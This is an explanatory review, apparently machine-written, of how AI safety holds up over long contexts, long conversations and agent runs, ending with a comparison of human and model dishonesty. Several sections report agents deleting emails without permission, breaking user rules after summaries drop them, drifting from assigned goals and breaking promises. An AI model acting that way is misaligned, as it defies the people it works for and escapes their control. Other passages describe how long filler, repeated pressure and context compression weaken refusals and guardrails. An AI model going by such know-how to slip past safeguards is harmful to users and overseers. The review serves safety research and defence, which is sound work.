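The average over all 15 models fell only from 100% to 95%, though Gemini 3 Flash, a recent model from a leading company, did badly. The scoring was lenient, because a response counted as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest score for harm. A model that never found the request would also have counted as safe. This may explain some of the safe responses, since GPT-OSS-20B correctly recovered harmless requests only 75% of the time with 64,000 tokens of text.

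Models have more trouble when they have to infer the harm, and the length of both the reasoning and the input matters. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested GPT-OSS-120B on 64,000-token inputs in which harmful aims were only implicit. The share of safe responses rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 63% at high effort, still below the 92% at high effort without the long text. This comparison covers one open model, and closed models may respond differently to extra effort.

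### Three possible causes

Anil and colleagues showed in 2024 that many examples of bad behavior in the context can change how a model behaves. Harmless filler contains no such examples, but researchers have proposed three other reasons why it might weaken refusals.

One is that the model's attention is spread over more text. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next step. The model gives every token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a harmful request is 100 tokens long and each of its tokens gets ten times the weight of a filler token. With *N* tokens of filler, the request's share of the attention is:

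1,000 / (1,000 + *N*)

The request gets half of the attention with 1,000 tokens of filler, and about 1% with 100,000. Real models can adjust the attention weights as the text grows, so the request's share may fall less steeply.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested how input length affects safety guardrails, which are models that check other models' inputs and outputs for harm. They hid harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length rose from 256 words to 32,768, the share of harmful passages that 15 guardrails caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points. The guardrails still recognized harmless samples about as well as before. WildGuard went from catching 86% of harmful passages to almost none, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 84% to 69%.

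To separate dilution from length, the researchers also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% in the Wikipedia text. Length alone therefore seems to account for roughly a third of the drop in the Wikipedia text, and dilution for most of the rest.

In the six guardrails whose internals the researchers examined, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five as the text grew 128-fold. Strengthening attention to the passage in a small set of the model's components raised detection by up to 6.4 percentage points, while doing the same in randomly chosen components had no benefit. Deleting everything except the passage raised detection from 48% to 70%. These results are good causal evidence that dilution weakens the detection of harm, though the modest gain from adjusting attention suggests that other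 factors matter too. The guardrails are classifiers, and an assistant deciding whether to refuse might behave differently.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that attention is the whole explanation. In one test, the researchers put filler between a problem and the question about it, then blocked the model from attending to the filler. Accuracy still fell about as much as when the model could attend to it, although the only difference from a short input was the distance between the problem and the question. In another test, with the filler visible, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word from inputs of 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on short inputs. These tests measured ability in areas such as mathematics and programming. If the same is true of refusals,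 a model could find a harmful request in a long input and be able to repeat it exactly, yet still not respond to it as it would in a short message.

The second proposed cause is that models make poor use of material in the middle of a long input, known as the "lost in the middle" problem. It has the least support as an explanation for failed refusals. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* found little sign that the position of the relevant text mattered. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked three small open models to pick out harmful sentences from mixed lists. The models missed more of them as the lists grew. They generally did best on sentences near the beginning, but sometimes did about as well on those in the middle of the longer lists.

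The third is that developers do most safety training on short inputs, so long ones are unfamiliar to the model. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this with *LongSafety*, a training dataset that shares its name with the benchmark above. They trained two models on safety examples averaging about 41,000 tokens, then trained fresh copies on the same questions and answers without the long text. Both versions also received ordinary training on long documents. The table shows how often each model chose the safe response in a multiple-choice test with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens.

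| | Before training | Short safety examples | Long safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.4% | 59.1% | 63.7% |

Long examples worked better in both models, but short ones produced more than three-fifths of the same improvement. Two widely used collections of short safety examples helped much less, adding about three points at most, so how closely the training questions match the test seems to matter at least as much as length. Choosing a safe option from a list is easier than writing a safe answer.

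Training on long inputs also helps with ability. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered a model's scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%. After the model was trained on questions surrounded by irrelevant text, the drop was only 10%.

There is direct evidence for both attention and training as causes. The attention experiments intervened inside guardrails, and the training experiment changed how chat models answered multiple-choice questions. None of these experiments tested the agents whose refusals moved in opposite directions, and neither attention nor training easily explains why GPT-4.1-nano refused more.

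### Making the input shorter

If length is the problem, one remedy is to shorten what the model reads. Chen, Wu and Hu split long texts into chunks and had guardrails check each one, which improved the average score of six guardrails by 22% across five benchmarks. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from it, which raised its scores on a long-context test by up to 4%.

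Context compression, which turns text into a compact set of numbers that the model reads in place of the words, can also weaken refusals. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) found that compressing harmful requests lowered the refusal rate from 96% to 37% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 63% to 11% in an older Mistral model. The requests were short, so length did not cause the drop. In the two models whose internals they examined, the compressed version kept the meaning of a request but no longer activated the internal pattern that normally leads to a refusal.

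The experiment was deliberately harsher than normal use, in which these systems usually compress a long document and leave the user's request as ordinary text. Nguyen and Lin argue that developers train compressors to preserve meaning but do not reward them for preserving refusals.

### Have larger context windows brought steadier refusals?

Larger context windows have not by themselves made refusals more reliable. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Google has offered a window of a million tokens since February 2024, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did too by March 2026. In the agent tests, Grok 4 Fast had the largest window of the four models, at two million tokens, but lost much of its tendency to refuse, while GPT-5 kept refusing with a window of 400,000 tokens. Similarly, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first of these million-token models, gave safe answers in 51.6% of Lu and colleagues'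 cases, compared with 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Newer models may well be steadier for other reasons, such as better safety training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 handled explicit requests perfectly at 64,000 tokens. But that length is only about 7% of GPT-6 Astra's maximum input, and filler of between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens disrupted Grok 4 Fast's work most sharply.

Developers do not appear to have published refusal rates by input length for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Their claims about the newest models are mostly about ability. For example, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. Such a model should be less prone to the confused refusals seen in GPT-4.1-nano, but it could also finish a harmful task that an older model would have lost track of.

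## Do rules and safeguards last through long conversations and agent runs?

Rules and safeguards often fail to last through long conversations and agent runs. The clearest cause is that agent software summarizes the history to save space and leaves a rule out of the summary. Models also sometimes stop following a rule that is still in their context. In those cases, the length of the text seems to matter less than its content, such as earlier lapses the model can copy.

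The experiments on long inputs add harmless filler to a single task, which changes little except the length. Over many turns, the user may also press harder, and the model's own replies become part of what it reads. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, distinguishes the number of steps a task takes from the amount of text a model can have in view. An agent can take thousands of steps with little text in view if its software keeps summarizing.

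### Long conversations with people in distress

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. It wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but much later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

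Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported progress. It described a new test made up of long conversations in which models were especially likely to fail. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in longer conversations.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs from earlier in a conversation. According to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in tests of long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

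OpenAI gave no base rates, so these figures don't show how often the model still responds unsafely. If the 50% is a relative increase, safe responses might have risen from 20% to 30%, leaving 70% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. The starting rate can't have been above two-thirds, because the final rate can't exceed 100%.

That is far below the 95% from October, so the two tests probably measured different things. In August 2025, OpenAI was worried that a model would stop doing what it had done correctly at the start of a conversation. The 2026 tests measured whether a model detected that earlier messages made an ordinary-looking request more serious. A longer conversation can make this easier to detect in one respect, because it gives the model more evidence.

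OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones for a limited time. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI again did not give base rates.

### Repeating a harmful request

In another kind of long conversation, the user keeps asking for something harmful. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models on two such requests, one for specialist medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played the user and kept pursuing the same goal. An AI classifier judged whether each reply was safe.

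Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply this had fallen to between 38% and 61%, and by the 51st to between 15% and 44%.

A model's first refusal is therefore poor evidence of what it will do after 50 attempts. But Salmani and Lewis caution that they did not isolate the effect of length, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own replies all changed together. If a model gives a harmful answer in its third reply, that answer is in its context when it writes the fourth, and the model may continue in the same way.

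The classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as safer later in the conversation, while the model's replies kept getting less safe. The replies therefore can't have become less safe only because the requests became more openly harmful. However, a user can still ask for the next part of a harmful answer with a harmless-looking follow-up question.

Researchers have run a cleaner experiment with rules that a user gives an agent. They put a long stretch of unrelated conversation in the middle and kept everything else the same.

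### A rule given early and needed later

Suppose a user tells an agent to clean up an inbox but to ask before deleting anything, and the agent complies. After many harmless exchanges about other things, the user tells it to resume the cleanup and doesn't repeat the rule. The agent starts deleting emails without asking.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, use this example to introduce a failure they call GHOST, short for "governance hazard from overlooked safety constraints across turns". They wrote 103 tasks involving email, files, finance and other everyday work. In one, the agent must back up a data file before deleting it, and the conversation in between is about Kyoto, Japanese writing and Bauhaus buildings.

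Each task came in four versions. The history was either short or long, and the user either restated the rule when resuming the task or left it in the earlier conversation. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, which attempted each version of each task five times. In the remaining runs, it did not complete the task.

| | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, rule restated | 89.3% | 1.0% |
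| Short history, rule not restated | 90.3% | 1.0% |
| Long history, rule restated | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| Long history, rule not restated | 76.3% | 12.4% |

GPT-5.5 had trouble only when the history was long and the user did not restate the rule. When the user restated the rule, a long history did almost no harm.

Shen and colleagues measure this with a difference in differences. They calculate how much safe completion changes when the user doesn't restate the rule, first with a long history and then with a short one, and subtract the second change from the first:

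(76.3 − 88.7) − (90.3 − 89.3) = −12.4 − 1.0 = −13.4

Not restating the rule lowered safe completion by 13.4 percentage points more when the history was long than when it was short. The extra drop appeared in all seven models studied, ranging from 5.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 36.7 for the small Qwen3.5-4B.

GPT-5.5 almost never broke the rule when the history was short, even though a user who leaves out a rule may seem to have dropped it there too. The omission may still explain part of the difference, because it may look more like a change of mind after a long digression.

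The "long" histories were only about 6,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of the input that leading models accept. A model can therefore fail to apply a rule long before its context is full. Because all the long histories were about the same length, the experiment can't show whether the problem keeps getting worse in longer ones.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that the company's models "were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", meaning long agent runs. When OpenAI trained a model to remember instructions better, the model stayed aligned for longer. The company published no figures for either finding.

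### How small risks add up

A long run can be dangerous even if the model follows its rules as reliably at the end as at the start, because it has more chances to break them. If the risk of a violation is at least *e* at every opportunity, the probability of at least one violation in *n* opportunities is at least:

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If the risk of a violation is 1% at each opportunity, the chance of getting through 100 opportunities without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one violation is therefore about 63%, compared with about 10% after ten opportunities and 95% after 300.

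Shen and colleagues prove this bound without assuming that the model's actions are independent. They do assume that the risk never falls below *e* as long as the agent has stayed safe so far. If the risk started at 1% and halved each time, the total risk would stay below 2% however long the run lasted.

The *n* in the formula is the number of opportunities to break the rule, not the number of turns or tokens. If an agent must ask before deleting, each deletion adds one to *n*, but messages about an unrelated topic such as Kyoto don't change it.

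Putting GPT-5.5's 12.4% into the formula would also be a mistake, because that figure is an average over different tasks. If the model always failed on the same 12% of tasks and never on the others, repeating one of the others would add no risk. Hägele and colleagues distinguish consistent errors from erratic ones, and only erratic errors make a failure more likely as the model repeats a task it usually gets right.

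The formula would give the same answer for 100 separate short conversations, so a violation late in a long run is not evidence that the rule had weakened. To show that a rule weakens, researchers have to compare the risk of a violation at early and late opportunities.

### Prohibitions and required actions

Rules that forbid something may fade faster than rules that require something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared the two kinds in 4,416 trials with 12 models, which acted as assistants investigating a fault in a web application.

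On the second turn, the model received a policy with eight rules. Three required it to include something in every response, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as using bullet points. Somewhere between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a long report on the fault, and a program checked which rules the report followed.

Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16, and 20% at turn 25. Every report included the incident number, so a company that checked only for that would have missed the decline.

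Gamage's explanation is that required actions reinforce themselves, because each response with an incident number gives the model another example to copy. A response without bullet points doesn't show that they are prohibited, so the only reminder is the original policy, which competes for attention with more and more text.

Gamage thinks this loss of attention is the main reason compliance falls, but did not measure attention and acknowledges another possible explanation, that the model copies its own earlier violations. When the model follows a ban on bullet points, nothing in its response shows that the ban exists. Once a few responses contain bullet points, the model has examples of breaking the rule.

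The evidence that prohibitions in general fade is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. Gamage recorded results for individual rules in only four models, and one, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all the rules throughout. Even Mistral Large 3 broke only two of the five prohibitions much more often at turn 25 than at turn 5. Its compliance with the ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%, but it still avoided headings, the first person and the word "however" in at least 87% of reports at turn 25.

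Some required actions were also missed. Qwen 3.5 included the incident number in every report but ended fewer than half of them with the required closing phrase.

These results fit the narrower claim that rules against strong habits fade. Models often use bullet points in long reports, but they can easily avoid the word "however". All eight rules were about formatting, so they were easy to check, but the results don't show whether a ban on revealing passwords would fade in the same way.

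### Drifting away from a goal

An agent can also gradually stop pursuing the goal it was given, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a stock-trading simulation. The agent's instructions might tell it to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, while it receives emails and news articles that contain arguments for profit but no order to change its goal.

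The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget invested in suitable stocks. If an agent invests 80% of its budget in low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2.

In a harder version, the agent pursued profit temporarily and then had to switch back to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, stuck to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Agents were generally worse at selling the stocks they had bought while pursuing profit than at choosing suitable new ones.

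Arike and colleagues then tested whether the distance from the original instruction caused the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance alone explains little of it.

Next, Arike and colleagues restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless text. The more of these replies the agent saw, the more it drifted, which suggests that agents copy patterns in their own past behavior. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive. One problem is that an agent that copies the meaningless text can't trade at all, so it gets a high drift score without having adopted a different goal.

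Newer models do much better in the basic test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading experiments. Inherited drift could matter for companies that give the early steps of a job to a cheap model and the later ones to a better model.

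Thinking before acting sometimes helped. Reasoning models resisted inherited drift better than other models when the agent was under pressure. In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its instructions to favor low emissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit with thinking off, but usually switched with thinking on. Reasoning may help a model notice that its recent behavior no longer matches its instructions. However, when Sonnet 4.5 took over from GPT-4o mini, it typically identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it, even with thinking on. Each condition had only ten runs.

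*Vending-Bench* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that the amount of text causes failures in long runs. Models ran a simulated vending-machine business, and even the best of them had runs that went badly wrong. Progress generally stalled well after the model's context had filled up, so the breakdowns were not directly related to how full it was. Typically, the agent misunderstood its situation, such as believing an order had arrived before it had, and then got stuck in a loop or abandoned the job.

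That fits the idea that risk accumulates, because a longer run offers more chances for one bad misunderstanding. But it is weaker evidence about safety, since an agent can run a business badly without breaking a rule.

### Rules lost in summaries

When a run becomes too long for the model's context, the agent's software usually has a model summarize the work so far, then deletes the history and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent can no longer read that rule.

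Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with another inbox in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent based on GPT-OSS-120B to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. It deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before its context was summarized. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran a similar experiment with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The table compares the two experiments. For Wang and colleagues, the figures in the last two columns are calculated from their counts. For Chen, those columns cover five of the seven models and include some runs in which text had been planted to influence the summary.

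| | Violations with full history | Violations after summary | Summary kept the rule | Summary dropped the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0% | 30% | 8% | 37% |
| Chen | 0% | 30% | 0% | 38% |

Chen also tested whether the missing rule caused the violations. The model GLM-5.1 never broke the rules when it had the full history of 5,900 tokens, but it broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left it out. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped. This is strong evidence that the omission caused this model's violations, although 5,900 tokens is too short to rule out other problems in much longer histories.

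An agent that can't see a rule can break it without meaning to. Models that had never received Chen's rules broke them 47% of the time, because sending a contract to an outside lawyer is an ordinary request. Summaries raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, but by only six for general safety norms that matched the model's safety training, such as protecting private data.

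Whether an agent follows rules can depend more on which model writes the summary than on which model acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke company-specific rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model.

Both experiments were partly artificial. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, and the rules survived more often in longer ones. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied leading models on long, realistic jobs. In one job, an agent had to recreate a program and was told not to copy the original, use the internet, or build on the original's code. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

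On the same kinds of jobs, the two models with million-token contexts that regularly summarized their history scored about the same when they did so more often. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but the rules existed only in the deleted conversation. A developer who looked only at the scores would therefore not notice that the rules were gone.

This also happens in real work. In recorded sessions between programmers and agents, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A rule that isn't relevant to the next step is easy to leave out of a summary meant to keep the task moving.

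The amount lost varies widely. The methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of such rules on average, but that average includes crude methods, such as keeping only the last five turns. GPT-5.4-mini kept as many as 98% in one setting and as few as 6.7% in another.

Where a developer puts a rule makes a large difference to how often models break it. In a test of three models, Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which many agent systems don't summarize. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's message and by 33 points when it came from a tool.

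### What restating a rule achieves

Reminders work well if they restate the rule itself. In the GHOST experiment, restating the rule after a long history cut GPT-5.5's unsafe completions from 12.4% to 1.0%. For the much weaker Qwen3.5-4B, a general reminder cut unsafe completions only from 31.1% to 28.0%, but they fell to 4.3% when a separate system found the relevant rule in the earlier conversation and added it to the new request.

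One reminder may not be enough after a summary. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule in the first message after the summary, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. This may be because the summary had changed the task. In their published example, the user asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails.

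Keeping the rules separate from the summary seems to work better. Wang and colleagues built a tool that copies rules from the conversation and attaches them to each summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. Chen inserted the original rule after every summary, which added only about 47 tokens, and none of the seven models broke it.

There is less evidence on how often to repeat a rule that is still in view. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every ten turns for Mistral Large 3 and every seven for Qwen 3.5. Both numbers are based on when compliance with the ban on bullet points fell below half. None of the experiment's three versions included a reminder, so the advice is untested.

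In a small study of conversations, a single safety instruction worked about as well as regular interventions to keep the model grounded. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues simulated nine users with unsupported beliefs, each in conversations of 12 turns. The regular interventions reduced the model's endorsement of those beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention. But 12 turns may be too few for the effect of a single instruction to fade, and nine simulated users are too few to detect a modest difference between the two approaches.

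Developers can also check an agent's actions before they happen instead of relying on it to remember its rules. Shen and colleagues combined their rule-finding system with a program that does this. If the agent tries to delete a file without a backup, the program makes the backup first or blocks the deletion. With both parts, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs. Its safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%, so the system did not prevent unsafe completions just by blocking work.

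The rules in this test mostly required one specific action before another, which a program can check easily. A rule such as "be discreet with clients" would be much harder to check. Zero failures in 515 runs also doesn't rule out a small risk. If the true failure rate were 0.5% and the runs were independent, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no failures in 515 runs. An agent with that risk at every opportunity would have about a 39% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 100 opportunities.

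## How far do the human findings carry over to models?

The human findings predict model behavior poorly, though they suggest useful experiments. Some researchers conclude that deliberation affects people and models in opposite ways, and others conclude that it affects them in the same way, but both groups rely on a few contested experiments for their evidence about people. Both people and models can gradually behave worse over long runs, but the causes seem to differ.

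### Two opposite comparisons

Yuan and colleagues contrast their models with humans, "who tend to become less honest given time to deliberate". For this they cite Capraro's 2017 deception game and his follow-up with Schulz and Rand. They also cite Greene and Paxton's brain scans, which linked lying to activity in regions used for mental control. But the dishonest people in that study showed extra activity there even when they held back from lying, so the scans don't show that control leads to lies.

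Two papers are a narrow basis for a claim about people in general. Capraro wrote or co-wrote both, and in both a lie cost another participant money. The meta-analysis by Köbis and colleagues found that intuition had no significant effect on such lies but increased lying when the victim was abstract. Yuan and colleagues found an effect in that same direction in models.

In the dilemma about a teammate's work, the victim is a specific person, so the closest human experiments are the ones that found no clear average effect. The remaining contrast is that reasoning made models more honest in these dilemmas, while people show no consistent change in similar situations. The model results also have exceptions, such as the MASK test reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less honest with reasoning on.

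*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) concludes that models resemble people, though it studies cooperation instead of honesty. In its main game, each of four players either keeps some points or puts them into a shared pot, which the game doubles and splits equally. Each point a player contributes returns only half a point to that player, so a player ends up with more by keeping the points. But if all four contribute, they all double their points.

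GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered at once, but in 33% after 15 steps of reasoning. Li and Shirado compare this with an experiment in which people who decided faster contributed more. However, GPT-4o had written the list of steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Steps like that give the model a goal as well as making it reason for longer.

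Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models. The table shows how often each contributed.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99% | 93% |

Only the Claude row compares a model with itself, and it has the smallest drop. Differences in training may explain much of the gap in the other rows.

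The human evidence is also fragile, because the link between intuition and cooperation disappeared when Kvarven and colleagues excluded a few experiments. Neither Li and Shirado nor Yuan and colleagues tested any people.

### Differences between people and models

A model gains nothing by recommending a lie, unlike a student who takes home more money by falsely reporting a six. Points in a game don't tempt a model either, unless its instructions or training make it pursue them. Taylor and Bergen study deception without deciding whether a model wants anything. They use a definition from research on animals, and count a message as deceptive if it is false and would help the model carry out its instructions if somebody believed it. But the Will hypothesis is about resisting temptation, so it has no clear meaning for a model that isn't tempted.

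Seconds and tokens also measure different things. A model's response time depends partly on the computers running it. In Li and Shirado's games, o1 took about 26 seconds to respond and GPT-4o about two, but that difference isn't equivalent to the one between a forced wait and a hurried choice. A person who has to wait may spend the time thinking about something else. A time limit can also stop a person from reading the question properly, whereas a model that answers at once has still processed every word.

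Hurried students in Munich often told the truth because they hadn't noticed they could lie. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a similar lapse in models, but there it led to broken promises. The models made public promises in games and could then break them to score more. Most of the models broke promises without any sign in their reasoning that they recognized it, although they may have recognized it without writing it down. The difference probably comes from the tasks, since a student can be honest just by repeating a number, while a model has to take its promise into account to keep it.

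A memory task takes up some of a person's mental capacity. In the first experiment in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, people remembered the right letter 95% of the time when they had two letters to hold in mind, but only 65% of the time when they had eight. With eight letters, they also took longer to roll a die and report the result, about 3.1 seconds instead of 2.0. A long context, such as a 300-page manual, gives a model more text to read but doesn't keep it busy in this way. The finding that busy people sometimes lie less is therefore no reason to expect more honesty from a model with a full context.

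Developers set a model's default through training and can change it in the next version, whereas psychologists can only measure the defaults people already have. Each participant in an experiment is also a different person, but 100 answers from GPT-4o all come from one model. Li and Shirado's 100 trials per game give a good estimate of what each model does, but their evidence about reasoning in general comes from only four pairs of models.

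### Does thinking work against the default?

The most promising link between the two literatures is that deliberation changes behavior relative to a default. According to Speer and colleagues, control helps people act against their default, while Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning moves models towards "honest defaults".

Speer and colleagues use "default" to mean what a person usually does without exerting control, while Yuan and colleagues use it to mean the more stable answer, which may not be the one the model gives first. To compare them, we can use the first meaning for both and ask what a model usually does when it answers at once.

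By that measure, Yuan and colleagues' open models were honest by default, and reasoning made them more honest. This seems to conflict with Speer and colleagues' account, which predicts that control would make a usually honest person cheat more. However, Speer and colleagues' stress experiment gave only weak support for that prediction.

Other models moved away from their defaults. GPT-4o usually contributed to the pot until it reasoned, and the distilled DeepSeek models refused most harmful requests until they reasoned. But DeepSeek V3 already seldom contributed, and its reasoning counterpart, R1, never did. The idea that thinking moves an agent relative to its default can fit all these results, but it is too vague to predict any of them.

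A more useful version would specify what happens to agents with different defaults. There are four simple possibilities.

| What thinking does | Usually honest agent | Usually dishonest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Works against the default | Becomes less honest | Becomes more honest |
| Favors honesty because it is more stable | Becomes more honest | Becomes more honest |
| Strengthens the usual answer | Becomes more honest | Becomes less honest |
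| Finds what pays | Becomes less honest | Becomes less honest |

Speer and colleagues' account fits the first row, and Yuan and colleagues' fits the second. For cooperation, Li and Shirado's results look most like the last row, because the reasoning models contributed less whether or not their counterparts usually contributed.

Researchers can test these possibilities more cleanly in models than in people, because they can create both kinds of agent. They could train one copy of a model to give mostly honest immediate answers and another to give mostly dishonest ones, then vary how long each reasons about new dilemmas.

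### Giving people and models the same task

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. In the study, people instructed machine agents on tasks where cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they could do so without telling the machine precisely what to do. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, adds that machines were often more willing than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

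That difference matters to anyone handing work to an AI agent, but it concerns obedience to a dishonest request, and an agent that obeys one might never lie on its own initiative. The comparison also doesn't show whether more time to think would make either people or machines refuse.

Researchers could test deliberation directly by giving people and models the same dilemmas, such as the one about a teammate's work. Half would choose at once, and half would first write eight sentences about the decision. The writing would give people and models a similar amount of visible deliberation, which researchers could compare.

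The stakes would also have to match for people and models. In one version, both would advise somebody else and gain nothing themselves. In another, both would act for themselves, with people keeping the money they earned and models told to earn as much as possible. The advice version would be the fairer comparison, because telling a model to earn money isn't the same as offering money to someone who wants it. If people and models responded to reflection in the same way when giving advice but differently when acting for themselves, the stakes would be the likely reason. Each version should include some lies that hurt a specific person and others that hurt only an institution, since who is hurt may matter in people.

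### How people slide into dishonesty

People also face situations something like a long agent run, in which the same temptation comes up again and again. Garrett and colleagues (2016) asked 55 people to advise a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. Each reward scheme lasted 60 rounds, and under one of them, advisers could earn more at their partner's expense by exaggerating the amount. They got no feedback, and their pay depended on one round chosen at random.

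Advisers exaggerated more over the rounds when they stood to gain. In a follow-up with 25 people, lies that helped only the partner started at about the same level as selfish lies, but only selfish lies grew reliably. Tiredness or a habit of naming bigger numbers should have affected both kinds of lie.

Brain scans of 25 of the original participants suggested a reason. The amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to lying over time, and a larger drop in its response from one lie to the next predicted a larger increase in lying afterwards. In PBS NewsHour's *Telling a lie makes way for the brain to keep lying* (2016), Tali Sharot, one of the researchers, said that people who cheat on their taxes feel bad the first time, which limits their dishonesty, but that the feeling fades with repetition. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist who was not involved, called the idea intriguing but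 said it needed testing in a larger sample.

Dishonesty doesn't always grow with repetition, though. In the first experiment in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, people rolled a die 90 times, and their average report fell slightly, from 3.82 in the first half to 3.70 in the second. The next experiment found no reliable change over time, even when one randomly chosen roll determined people's pay, as in the penny-jar experiment. These results don't refute the earlier one, because the tasks were different, but they suggest that repetition alone isn't enough to make dishonesty grow.

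Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015), in *The slippery slope*, tested whether people cheat more when temptation increases gradually. In one of their four studies, 92 people judged which side of a box contained more dots, over 50 rounds, and could earn more by giving false answers. Opportunities to cheat increased gradually for one group and appeared suddenly in the last five rounds for the other. Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, later found that 12 of the 46 people in the gradual group had ended up cheating at every opportunity, compared with 3 of the 46 in the sudden group.

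The gradual group also agreed more with excuses for cheating, and the researchers think these excuses led to the constant cheating. But they measured agreement just before the final rounds, after all 15 constant cheaters had begun cheating. The excuses may have followed the cheating.

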